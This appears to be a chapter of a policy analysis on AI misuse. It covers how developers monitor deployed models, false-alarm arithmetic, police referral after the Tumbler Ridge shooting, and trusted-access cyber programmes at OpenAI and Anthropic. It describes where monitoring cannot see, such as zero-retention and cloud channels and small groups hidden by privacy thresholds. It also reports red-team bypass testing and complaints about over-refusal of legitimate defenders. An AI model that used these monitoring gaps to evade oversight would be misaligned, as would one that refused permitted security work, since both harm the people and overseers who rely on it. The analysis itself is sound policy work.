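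Evidence that a government was behind an operation is usually weaker than evidence that the operation took place. Anthropic has high confidence that the Iranian units belonged to domestic security bodies, but only low confidence that someone recruiting informants among Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security. Readers without the underlying records cannot judge whether these confidence ratings are right.

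Critics have made this complaint about the September report as a whole. The National (2026) quoted an X user who objected that Anthropic makes claims that "cannot be verified" and that the media repeats them without asking meaningful questions. Anthropic says it released the cases because it has a responsibility to disclose malicious use of its services, but this does not address the complaint about verification. The report's lists of domains and addresses are a better answer, since other security teams can search their own records for them.

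Developers also have commercial reasons to publish misuse reports. A dramatic case can make a model look powerful and its developer look vigilant. WDBO pointed out that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn and that the report appeared two days after one of its researchers resigned over safety. But a report can also embarrass the developer, which gives it a reason not to publish. Anthropic, for example, admitted that its safeguards had worked unevenly against Chinese surveillance.

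Developers have a clearer self-interest when they report copying. OpenAI and Anthropic hold separate records, so their accounts support each other, but both compete with the companies they accuse and want governments to help stop the practice. A finding by a court, or by an auditor with access to both sides' records, would be more persuasive than another competitor's account.

Independent databases cannot yet fill this gap. MITRE's catalogue helps security teams compare techniques across attacks, but its entry on GTG-1002 describes one campaign and was not meant to measure how common such campaigns are. A database compiled from news stories would mostly contain cases that developers chose to publish, because most of those stories are based on developers' threat reports. It could also count one operation several times. The dating network, for example, might appear once for each company whose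 models it used.

Even the basic units differ between sources. OpenAI has counted networks, Guru and colleagues counted accounts, and Anthropic, in its reports on copying, counted exchanges. To compare channels, an outside auditor could draw a random sample of accounts from each, including accounts nobody had flagged, and review them all by the same standard. This would cost far more than writing up known cases and would intrude on the privacy of innocent users, but it would catch some of the misuse the developer had missed.

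## Monitoring deployed models

Developers find much of the misuse they report by monitoring their own services, checking what people ask a model to do and what it answers. In the formula for expected harm, monitoring lowers r, the share of attempts that the developer fails to stop. It works only where the developer can see the requests, and even there, harmful requests may be so rare that most alarms are false.

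### From a message to a suspended account

The first check happens during the conversation, when a classifier examines the user's request, the model's answer or both. The service can then block the answer, steer the model towards a safer one or show a helpline number. Because the user is waiting, this check has to be fast and use little compute, which limits how much of the earlier conversation it can take into account. In voice conversations, transcription adds delays and errors.

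The model may also refuse a request by itself, but the developer learns of the refusal only if another system records it. The developer also can't rely on the model alone. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI has acknowledged that its model's safety behaviour can weaken over long conversations.

Later analysis of stored messages can be slower and more thorough. A larger model can read a whole conversation, or several weeks of conversations, and find patterns that aren't visible in a single exchange, as with the dating apps whose invented personas looked like ordinary role-play. A developer that learns of a new kind of abuse can also search old records for it. The first victims may already have lost their money by then, so this analysis mostly prevents further attempts.

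Analysts next look for other accounts belonging to the same person or group, since banning one account would leave the others running. A shared payment card, telephone number or device can suggest a link, as can nearly identical requests. In February 2026, OpenAI reported banning a network of accounts that posed as a dating agency to defraud young men in Indonesia. The network used both requests typed into ChatGPT and an automated chatbot. But apparent links can mislead, since hundreds of students in one residence may share an internet address.

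Human reviewers then look at the cases that software cannot settle. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice-president for global policy said that reviewers consider whether the user broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account to the police (O'Leary, 2026). A user can break the rules badly enough to lose an account without meeting the standard for a referral.

A person whose account is suspended can open another, so OpenAI runs a system that tries to recognise people it has already banned.

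When OpenAI finds child sexual abuse material, it reports it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house that reviews reports and forwards them to the police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 of these reports for the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. OpenAI says it may submit several reports about the same user or image, so this is not a count of offenders. For threats of violence, by contrast, OpenAI decides for itself whether to contact the police.

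Police and other agencies can also ask for a user's data. OpenAI (2026) says it discloses data to governments only in response to valid legal process or when it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury. It received 794 government requests in the first half of 2026, up from 309 in the previous six months. Ten of the 309 were emergency requests, and OpenAI disclosed data for one of them. Government requests usually come from existing investigations, so they cannot replace a warning from the developer about someone the police are not investigating.

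### Measuring use without reading messages

A developer may want to learn how people use a model without having its staff read their conversations. Chatterji and colleagues studied one message from each of about 1.1 million sampled ChatGPT conversations, but saw only the categories that language models assigned to the messages. A program first removed personal details. The models then classified each message by features such as its topic and whether it concerned paid work, using part of the preceding conversation as context.

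Classifying a sample of messages works well for common uses but badly for rare misuse. About 10 per cent of messages asked for tutoring or teaching, which gives more than 100,000 examples in a sample of about 1.1 million. If one message in a million were harmful, the same sample would contain about one harmful message, and a classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless message in a thousand would flag about 1,100 harmless ones.

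Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in December 2024, sorts conversations by topic without a preset list of categories. A language model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio then groups similar conversations, writes a title and description for each group, and arranges the groups under broader headings. It drops groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, since a description of a tiny group could identify someone. A final automated check looks for any remaining private information.

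Clio can reveal coordinated abuse because it finds patterns that nobody thought to look for. Anthropic said Clio had helped find a network of accounts generating spam for search engines, although the individual conversations did not obviously break any rules. Clio also exposed mistakes by classifiers that had flagged harmless questions about combat in the game Dungeons & Dragons.

The minimum group size protects privacy, but it also hides misuse by only one or two people, so a summary of thousands of conversations would not show a single person planning an attack. When a summary does show a suspicious group, the developer has to trace the accounts behind it before banning anyone, which gives up some of the privacy the method was meant to protect.

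### What the developer sees in each channel

A developer sees the most about its users in its own consumer app. When our tenant logs in to ChatGPT to ask about her rental contract, OpenAI can connect the question with her earlier chats, her account details and any subscription payments. OpenAI keeps her saved chats until she deletes them, then removes them within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal duties. If she does not log in, OpenAI can still check the question but has little to connect it with.

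Through the API, the developer sees the requests and answers but may not know what the customer's software does with them. In 2025, OpenAI kept API requests and answers for up to 30 days by default to look for abuse.

Some approved customers have zero data retention, meaning the provider does not store their requests and answers after processing them. A hospital or law firm may need this to protect its clients. Classifiers can still check each request as it passes through, and the developer still knows who the paying customer is. But human reviewers have no text to read, and nobody can search past requests for a newly discovered kind of abuse. The research platform in Anthropic's virus case used a service with such an arrangement.

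On a cloud platform, the company that runs the computers may do much of the monitoring. Amazon stated in its 2025 documentation that the developers of models on its Bedrock service had no access to customers' prompts or answers. Microsoft ran its own abuse monitoring for OpenAI's models on Azure. When a cloud company finds a new kind of misuse, the developer may not learn of it unless that company reports it. Cloud marketplaces bring in about half of Anthropic's revenue, so a large part of a developer's business can depend on this cooperation. However, a sale through a marketplace does not show whose computers ran the model.

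Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, says that it monitors for misuse where it has direct visibility. It does not see requests when customers run its models on their own computers.

Downstream products create a different problem, because one API key may carry the requests of millions of end users. Revoking the property website's key to stop one abusive visitor would cut off all the others.

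A website can attach an end-user identifier to each request, a code that stays the same for each visitor. The website usually creates it by scrambling an email address or username so that the developer does not receive the original. OpenAI and Anthropic both accept these identifiers. The developer can then see that 40 requests for threatening letters came from one visitor, and the website can block that visitor without the developer having to revoke the website's key.

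A user code is only as reliable as the company that supplies it. A website without logins may have to assign a new code to every browser session. A person who uses three products usually has three unrelated codes, so the developer cannot easily tell that they belong to one person. A dishonest customer can invent thousands of users to make one automated operation look like a busy website.

| Channel | What the developer can check | What it may be unable to see |
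|---|---|---|
| Consumer app, with an account | Messages, earlier chats and account details | The same person's other accounts |
| Consumer app, logged out | Messages in one browser session | Earlier visits and any name |
| Direct API | Requests and answers, for a limited time | What the customer's software does with them |
| API with zero data retention | Requests and answers as they pass through | Any text for later analysis or human review |
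| Cloud platform | Whatever the platform's terms allow, sometimes no messages at all | Customers' requests and identities |
| Downstream product | Requests under one key, perhaps with end-user codes | Who the users are, and their activity elsewhere |

### Why most alarms may be false

ChatGPT's consumer plans handled 2,627 million messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose that one message in a million is harmful, or about 2,600 a day, and that a classifier detects 95 per cent of these but also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless messages.

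The classifier would correctly flag about 2,500 messages a day and wrongly flag about 2.6 million, so only one flag in about 1,050 would be right. This happens even though the classifier is wrong about only one harmless message in a thousand, because harmless messages far outnumber harmful ones.

A second check can remove most of the false flags. If it also detects 95 per cent of the harmful messages it receives, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones, about 2,400 true flags and 26,000 false ones remain, so about one flag in 12 is right. If a human reviewer needs three minutes for each flag and works six hours a day, reviewing everything the first check flagged would take about 22,000 people, while reviewing what remains after the second would take about 240. However, the two checks together miss about 10 per cent of harmful messages, compared with 5 per cent for the first alone.

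This result depends on the two checks making independent errors. Two classifiers that process the same text may make the same errors. For example, if one wrongly flags a crime novelist's murder scene, the other could easily do the same.

| Invented scenario | True flags a day | False flags a day | How many are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 2,500 | 2.6 million | 1 in 1,050 |
| Second check with independent errors | 2,400 | 26,000 | 1 in 12 |
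| Second check passes on a fifth of the false flags | 2,400 | 525,000 | 1 in 220 |
| First check only, with one message in 10,000 harmful | 250,000 | 2.6 million | 1 in 12 |

As the last row shows, a classifier can look much better without improving if what it searches for is more common. A developer that reports how many of its flags were correct should therefore also report how it chose the messages.

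Account history provides information that a single message lacks. Suppose that a million ordinary users each send 100 harmless messages in a month, and that the classifier has the same 0.1 per cent false-positive rate, with independent errors. About 95,000 users would receive at least one false flag, but only about 150 would receive three or more. An abuser who sent ten harmful messages would almost certainly receive at least three flags. Waiting for the third flag would spare most wrongly flagged users a review, but it would give the abuser more time to act.

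A real classifier's errors are unlikely to be that independent. The crime novelist may trigger it every day, as may a nurse who asks about overdoses or a researcher who studies extremism. An account's history can also help these users, because a reviewer who sees six months of chapters is less likely to mistake the next murder scene for a plan. But a developer can use that history only if it keeps the messages, and a new account has none.

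### When to tell the police

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada. CP24 (2026) reported that she shot her mother and half-brother at home before killing a teacher's aide and five pupils at the local secondary school. About 25 people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

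OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. O'Leary says in her letter that an automated system detected the account and that human reviewers then considered the violation and whether to refer the case to the police. They did not find "credible and imminent planning", the standard for a referral at the time, so OpenAI closed the account and did not contact the police until after the shooting.

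The *Wall Street Journal*, citing anonymous sources, reported that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California, claiming that the company ignored its own reviewers' advice to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), as Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* reports. No court has ruled on that allegation. O'Leary's letter does, however, confirm that software found the account, people reviewed it, and OpenAI decided against a referral.

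The ban did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT either. She used a second account, which OpenAI's system for recognising banned users missed. OpenAI found the account only after the police released her name, and then shared it with them. Missing the account was a separate failure, because a better system for linking accounts could have brought her back to the reviewers' attention even under the old standard.

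OpenAI has since loosened that standard. Its criteria now account for users who may be about to commit violence but have not discussed the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioural experts help with hard cases. O'Leary says OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it were discovered today.

She also writes that work on the new criteria began "several months ago", so it had probably started before the shooting, but she does not say when they took effect. If OpenAI was already using them before 10 February, checking old bans against them could have led to a referral in time. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked for such a check in March, wanting OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the previous year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). His office later said that OpenAI had undertaken a review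 of past cases and was in direct contact with the RCMP's cybercrime centre, but that it was too early to call these steps sufficient (Narcity, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*).

Nobody can be sure that a referral would have prevented the shooting, though the province argues that one telephone call to the RCMP could have (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). Castanet reports that the police had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns. A warning from OpenAI might have changed how officers saw those visits, or it might have led to one more visit with the same result. A coroner's inquest will examine the role of AI, how the weapons were acquired and the availability of mental health services (JURIST, 2026, *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler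 Ridge mass shooting*).

In hindsight, it is also easy to overlook the false alarms. Suppose a developer bans 20,000 accounts a year for violent content, and ten of their owners go on to attack somebody. If the developer referred every account to the police, they would investigate 2,000 people for each attacker. If reviewers referred only 500 accounts, including those of seven attackers, the police would investigate about 70 people for each attacker, but three attackers would go unreported. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are not public. Whatever the real numbers are, a lower threshold for referral would miss fewer attackers but lead the police to investigate more people who would never have hurt anyone.

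### The privacy objection

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, opposes a legal duty to report users to police at a low threshold. He argues that it would encourage companies to watch users more closely and could expose innocent people to police investigation. He adds that the same rule would presumably extend to emails, text messages and stored documents, since technology companies handle nearly everything people write.

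Others worry about how much companies know and how often they will be wrong. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, told BetaKit that AI companies already hold very sensitive information and have wide discretion over it, and that requiring them to share it with the police would make this worse (*OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the same university, pointed out that earlier systems for reporting child abuse images caught parents who had photographed their children in the bath (CityNews, *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review*, 2026). OpenAI said one reason for its own caution is that a police visit can be distressing, according to Seekyoursounds.

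Reporting users to the police may also make people less safe. Someone with violent thoughts may tell a chatbot what they would not tell anyone else, and the chatbot can encourage them to get help. If people expect a police visit, some will keep quiet, though the evidence from Tumbler Ridge does not show how many.

One reply is that a law would set a common standard for a power developers already use when they monitor conversations and decide whom to report. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, argues that AI companies cannot be trusted to choose their own reporting thresholds and that Canada needs a national minimum. Geist accepts that companies need to monitor and sometimes escalate, but thinks they should be accountable for having a sound process and following it.

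His comparison with email is also open to question. An email provider carries messages between people, while a chatbot produces half of the conversation. Its developer therefore has more responsibility for what happens in the conversation, though what the user writes is no less private.

A narrower duty would apply only to what reviewers had already found. Under American law, for example, providers must report child sexual abuse material they know about but do not have to search for it. The narrower duty would limit the pressure to monitor everybody, but it would also give developers a reason to look less carefully, since a developer that never reviews a conversation has nothing to report.

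Canada's proposed law is closer to Geist's position than to Eby's. The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. It would require chatbot companies to describe any procedure for alerting the police to a risk of death or serious injury and to publish how often they use it, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026). DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) notes that the bill requires this disclosure but not a report after each incident. A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, could issue guidance on when companies should contact the police, according to GALA, a network of advertising lawyers.

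The bill would also require a chatbot to act immediately if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure themselves or someone else. It would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. The police would be involved only if somebody decided to call them, so a false alarm would do less harm than a mistaken referral to the police. False alarms could still be numerous. If a service with 2,627 million messages a day wrongly interrupted the conversation after one message in a million, it would interrupt about 2,600 conversations a day.

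Fines could make companies even more cautious. CityNews' *Civil liberties group says digital safety bill risks censorship, 'shadow banning'* (2026) reported that the Canadian Civil Liberties Association told a parliamentary committee the bill could lead social media platforms to suppress lawful but controversial posts. A chatbot company that faces a penalty of up to 3 per cent of its global revenue has a similar reason to interrupt too often. The bill was still in committee in late November 2026, and had yet to pass both the House of Commons and the Senate, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking as they urge MPs* (2026).

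### What outsiders can see

OpenAI publishes its child-safety reports and the number of government requests it receives. Its transparency page doesn't give the number of users it refers to the police on its own initiative, so readers cannot tell how many referrals resulted from the changes made after Tumbler Ridge. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires OpenAI to publish regular reports on content moderation, including its use of automated tools and human moderators.

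Authorities with legal powers can obtain more information, though companies may resist. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February 2026 for its policies and practices and for details of its applications' interactions with Van Rootselaar. The commissioner's office says OpenAI did not comply. The office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the information, and OpenAI then asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

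The RCMP, by contrast, said that every company it had approached for information about the attack had complied. The police need evidence about one crime, whereas the privacy commissioner is examining how ChatGPT uses personal information and whether its answers could influence behaviour. A company may cooperate with a criminal investigation and still resist a broader inquiry into its practices. Narcity reported that the Canadian AI Safety Institute is also reviewing OpenAI's practices.

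Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from developers, evaluate models itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers do not give outside researchers routine access to users' conversations.

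Under the same Act, developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must report serious incidents. The definition covers events that an AI system led to directly or indirectly, such as deaths, serious harm to health or property, and major disruption of essential infrastructure. A monitoring failure that caused no such harm would not qualify, even if it revealed a weak safeguard. If a former user committed a shooting, the developer would have to judge whether the chatbot contributed, and the evidence for that is mostly in the developer's own records.

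Audits could cover the failures that caused no reported harm. Canada's proposed regulator would audit companies for compliance and could give accredited researchers access to their data under confidentiality and security conditions (Government of Canada, *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*). But auditors would also need to know what to look for. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

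When misuse is rare, reading a random sample of messages is an impractical way to measure how much of it a classifier misses. If one message in a million were harmful, an auditor would have to read about 100 million to find 100. It would be more practical to read mostly messages that the classifier almost flagged, add a smaller random sample of the rest, and adjust the results for the uneven sampling. The auditor could also plant harmless test messages that imitate misuse and count how many reach a reviewer. This would not reveal any user's conversations, and the auditor could run the same test through the app, the API and a cloud platform.

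## Restricting access by identity and purpose

Monitoring can catch misuse only after someone has sent a request. Developers can also decide in advance which users may make which requests, based on who they are and why they want the model.

The effect of such a restriction depends on the policy it is compared with. The developer of a model that is good at finding software flaws could give everyone the full model, give everyone a limited version that refuses the riskiest requests, or give the full model only to approved users and the limited version to everyone else. The third policy should lead to less misuse than the first. It adds some risk compared with the second, but gives defenders more help.

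As an invented example, suppose 100,000 people want the full model and 100 of them intend harm. An approval process turns away 90 of the 100, but 40 per cent of the honest users never apply or fail a check. About 60,000 honest users and ten attackers then get the full model. Full release would also have given it to the other 90 attackers and about 40,000 honest users. The benefit of turning away the 90 attackers depends on whether they can get a similar model elsewhere.

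### What the checks establish

A consumer app can estimate whether a user is an adult or a child from signals such as the topics the user raises, and it can ask for an identity document if the user disputes the result. Suppose 5 per cent of users are under 18 and the estimate is right 90 per cent of the time for both groups. Among 1,000 users, the app would flag 45 of the 50 children but also 95 of the 950 adults, so about two-thirds of the people it flagged would be adults. Age estimation can protect young users from unsuitable content, but it does little against misuse, because an adult fraudster would pass the check.

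A developer can also verify an organisation before letting its API account use certain models. It checks that the organisation exists and that an identifiable person is responsible for the account, which is a stricter check than the text-message verification OpenAI requires for a first API key. But this doesn't identify the people who use a product the organisation builds with the API.

Know-your-customer checks at cloud companies apply the same idea to rented computing. They could cover people whom model developers can't check, because someone who downloads a large open-weight model may have to rent machines to run it.

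Under trusted access, the developer checks an applicant's identity, account security and intended work before relaxing some safeguards for that applicant.

### Cloud customers and privacy

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when one of them trained certain large AI models. A year later, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. The requirement would not have covered a criminal who ran a downloaded model without training one.

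*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, June 2026) still described know-your-customer checks for cloud companies as a past proposal. It cites an objection from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, that the checks are incompatible with other rules, such as privacy rules. Cloud companies would have to collect identity records on large numbers of customers, nearly all of them innocent, and those records can leak.

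Goemans and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggest monitoring a small part of cloud use instead. When a cloud company hosts a model for customers, software could keep and inspect particular records only if a highly accurate classifier detects a specific kind of misuse, such as work on a pathogen. The company could also look for unusual surges in computing, because some harmful tasks, such as searching code for flaws, benefit from running a model for a long time.

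Acting only when two signals appear together, discussion of attacks and heavy use of computing, would reduce false alarms, as a second check does for flagged messages. But both would often appear for innocent reasons, since a security firm may discuss attacks and use a lot of computing in its normal work. If the provider has verified a customer's business, it could leave the customer's records alone when the activity fits that business.

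This would not work as well for customers who rent bare machines and run their own models, because the cloud company does not normally see what those models process. Goemans and colleagues doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable, and they say nobody has studied its feasibility in depth. Cloud companies would also have to coordinate, or a customer could move to one that did not monitor.

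### OpenAI's trusted access for cybersecurity

Developers have gone further with their own models. OpenAI began a pilot programme in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a framework based on identity and trust, intended partly to help people whom the safeguards had wrongly caught. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, if the company's systems flagged an account for suspicious security work, they sent its requests to another model, and the user could regain access by joining the programme. OpenAI accepted that joining would not suit everyone and planned, in most cases, to judge individual requests instead of whole accounts.

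In April, OpenAI added more tiers and gave the highest one access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained for security work. In August it reorganised the programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models with fewer refusals. Daybreak Red adds specialised models that will also write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw, so that a security team can prove the flaw is real.

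Individuals can apply only for Blue. According to OpenAI, they must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, verify their identity and sign in with a hardware security key, a small device without which a stolen password is useless. Organisations follow a separate process and can apply for either tier. OpenAI may ask about their security work and which accounts they will use. Approved users have to turn on the looser safeguards, and they may not build them into products for customers, which would give access to people OpenAI had never checked.

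Identity is much easier to check than purpose. A request to break into a server can look the same whether or not the server's owner agreed to the test. OpenAI requires users to work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and relies on legal attestations and monitoring to enforce this.

The identity checks can also fail. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, the company found a technical fault in its verification process, removed the affected individuals' access to Blue and told them to reapply. The guide calls this OpenAI's error but does not give the number of accounts affected.

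The limits became stricter with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified the model as the company's first at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

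The public version of Astra reviews code for security problems but refuses to write exploits that demonstrate a flaw, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*. At first, only a small group of testers had access to its full cyber capabilities. OpenAI expected to extend them to Daybreak Blue next, but in late November 2026 it still offered Astra with fewer refusals only to Red organisations. It applied the same restriction to the GPT-6.2 models, whose safety tests it published on 17 November in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

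| Model | Ordinary user | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

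An approved Blue user must therefore choose between OpenAI's strongest model with ordinary refusals and a weaker one that refuses less.

OpenAI released its newest specialised model on 5 November, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. An organisation using the model through the API must send its requests from approved internet addresses. Someone who copied the organisation's API key could not use the key from elsewhere, but an intruder inside the organisation's network might be able to.

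### What OpenAI's results measure

OpenAI tested how often its models carry out advanced security requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them for ordinary users and 2.0 per cent with Blue access. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3 per cent, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 per cent.

Blue removes the separate programs that screen requests, but it made little difference because the model itself still refuses. The test included only advanced requests, so it does not show how much Blue helps with everyday work such as analysing malicious software. It also measured whether the model answers, not what defenders achieve with the answers.

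The limited version of Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of tests that try to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's testers chose these requests, so the remaining 8.5 per cent is not an estimate of the share of real attacks that succeed.

OpenAI has also reported on the flaws its restricted models can find. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) cites CyberScoop's report that GPT-6 Cyber found at least 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser and developed exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. TechCrunch instead described 948 potential issues and said the search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per issue. The difference matters because a potential issue may turn out to be harmless. CyberScoop reported that the software's owners had received reports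 of all the flaws and patched them.

These are reasons for defenders to have the model, but they do not show that checking identities reduced misuse. To show that, OpenAI would need to compare misuse among approved users with misuse among similar people who had the same model without the checks. In its August and September announcements, OpenAI did not report that comparison or how many honest applicants it turned away.

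### One Anthropic model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic began with a much tighter restriction, giving ordinary users no version of Claude Mythos Preview. It released the model in early April 2026 with what *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, calls strictly limited distribution. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), only a handful of organisations had access because Anthropic considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a wider release.

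On 9 June, less than three months later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes it as safe for general use. Anthropic now screened the public's requests instead of refusing the public access to models of this class. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted, and Anthropic reserved it for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

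Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next version. Its *Made with Fable 5.1*, published on 1 September 2026, explains that Fable 5.1 is generally available and that Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users. Fable users can use the model to search source code for flaws but not to write exploits. Requests for exploits or test attacks on a system go to one of Anthropic's Opus models instead, as do requests about research and development in the life sciences.

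Applicants for looser safeguards go through one of two programmes. The Cyber Verification Program, for defensive security work, offered only Opus and Sonnet models in September, with access to Mythos planned for the near future. The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, had enrolled its first participants by then. It removes only the safeguards that would interfere with professional research. Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations at the time.

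Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards, so comparing their scores gives an estimate of how much those safeguards reduce performance for ordinary users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of software work, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent. Some of the five-point gap could be chance, but handing cybersecurity tasks to a weaker model, as the safeguards do, should lower the score. Fable 5.1 still did much better than Fable 5, which scored 42.0 per cent, so someone who cared only about this kind of work would prefer the new model despite its restrictions.

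Anthropic also reduced how often the safeguards interrupt people. Programmers using Claude Code could expect about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than with Fable 5's earlier safeguards. Part of this fall reflects a rule change rather than better accuracy, because Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for software flaws. For harmless medical and elementary biology questions, interventions fell by 85 per cent.

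Fewer interruptions could mean that more harmful requests get through. Anthropic commissioned tests from two outside organisations and reported no evidence of a critical-severity bypass of the cyber safeguards. Its announcement addresses interruptions but does not estimate the share of harmful requests that the new safeguards miss.

Interrupting users too often can harm safety as well as sales. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes customers' requests to different models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. If they move to a model with weaker safeguards, Anthropic no longer sees their requests, and the other developer may check them less carefully.

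### How long a restriction can last

Someone OpenAI or Anthropic turns away can download an open-weight model and run it without approval. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, put two leading Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

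If the institute's range also applied to GPT-6 Astra, a model with similar cyber capabilities could become available to anyone between January and April 2027, counting from OpenAI's announcement on 1 September. This is an extrapolation, and the typical lag may not hold for an unusually large advance. A model that matches Astra on a test may also be less reliable in a real attack. OpenAI accepts in its cybersecurity plan that a few American laboratories are unlikely to keep these capabilities to themselves for long.

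Some attackers may not have to wait that long. Goemans and colleagues point out that a weaker model can partly make up for its lower ability by working on a problem for longer. They cite DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model that beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text to work through the problems. A group that can pay for the extra computing could do the same.

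Developers can also shorten the lag by training an open-weight model on a restricted model's answers. Anthropic has blocked one common method of doing this for API accounts created since 1 September 2026, and it intends to extend the block to all users with future models. Until then, older accounts are more useful than new ones for copying Claude.

The lag may be longer for people who cannot afford or set up the machines that a large open-weight model needs. But a criminal service could host the model and sell them cheap access. Checks at cloud companies would then matter more, because the original developer would no longer control the model.

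A delay of a few months helps if defenders can finish something in that time. Suppose a restricted model finds a serious flaw on the first day and the software's maintainers publish a fix immediately. The table shows how many machines remain exposed if their owners install the fix at different rates.

| Share of exposed machines fixed each month (invented) | Still exposed after 4 months | Still exposed after 7 months |
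|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 13 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 41 per cent | 21 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 81 per cent | 70 per cent |

Delaying wider access to a model helps a lot with a browser that updates itself, but much less with hospital equipment that nobody has updated in years. The delay also helps less if defenders do not have the restricted model and cannot use the time to look for flaws.

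Developers can repeat the delay with each new model. Attackers who depend on open-weight models would then stay several months behind the defenders with trusted access, even though each capability eventually reached everyone. This works only while the lag lasts and approved defenders use their lead.

Biological misuse differs from cyber misuse because people cannot be protected against a pathogen as quickly as a browser can be patched. Restricting access for a few months would help if governments and companies used the time to improve screening of DNA orders or to stockpile medicines. Otherwise the restriction would mostly postpone the risk, although postponing a rare catastrophe still has value.

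### Who is left out

The delay may hurt defenders who do not qualify for access. According to The Vanguard USA, TechCrunch reported that some security researchers thought the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol support part of this complaint, since Blue access raised the completion rate for advanced requests by only half a percentage point. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) also reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models.

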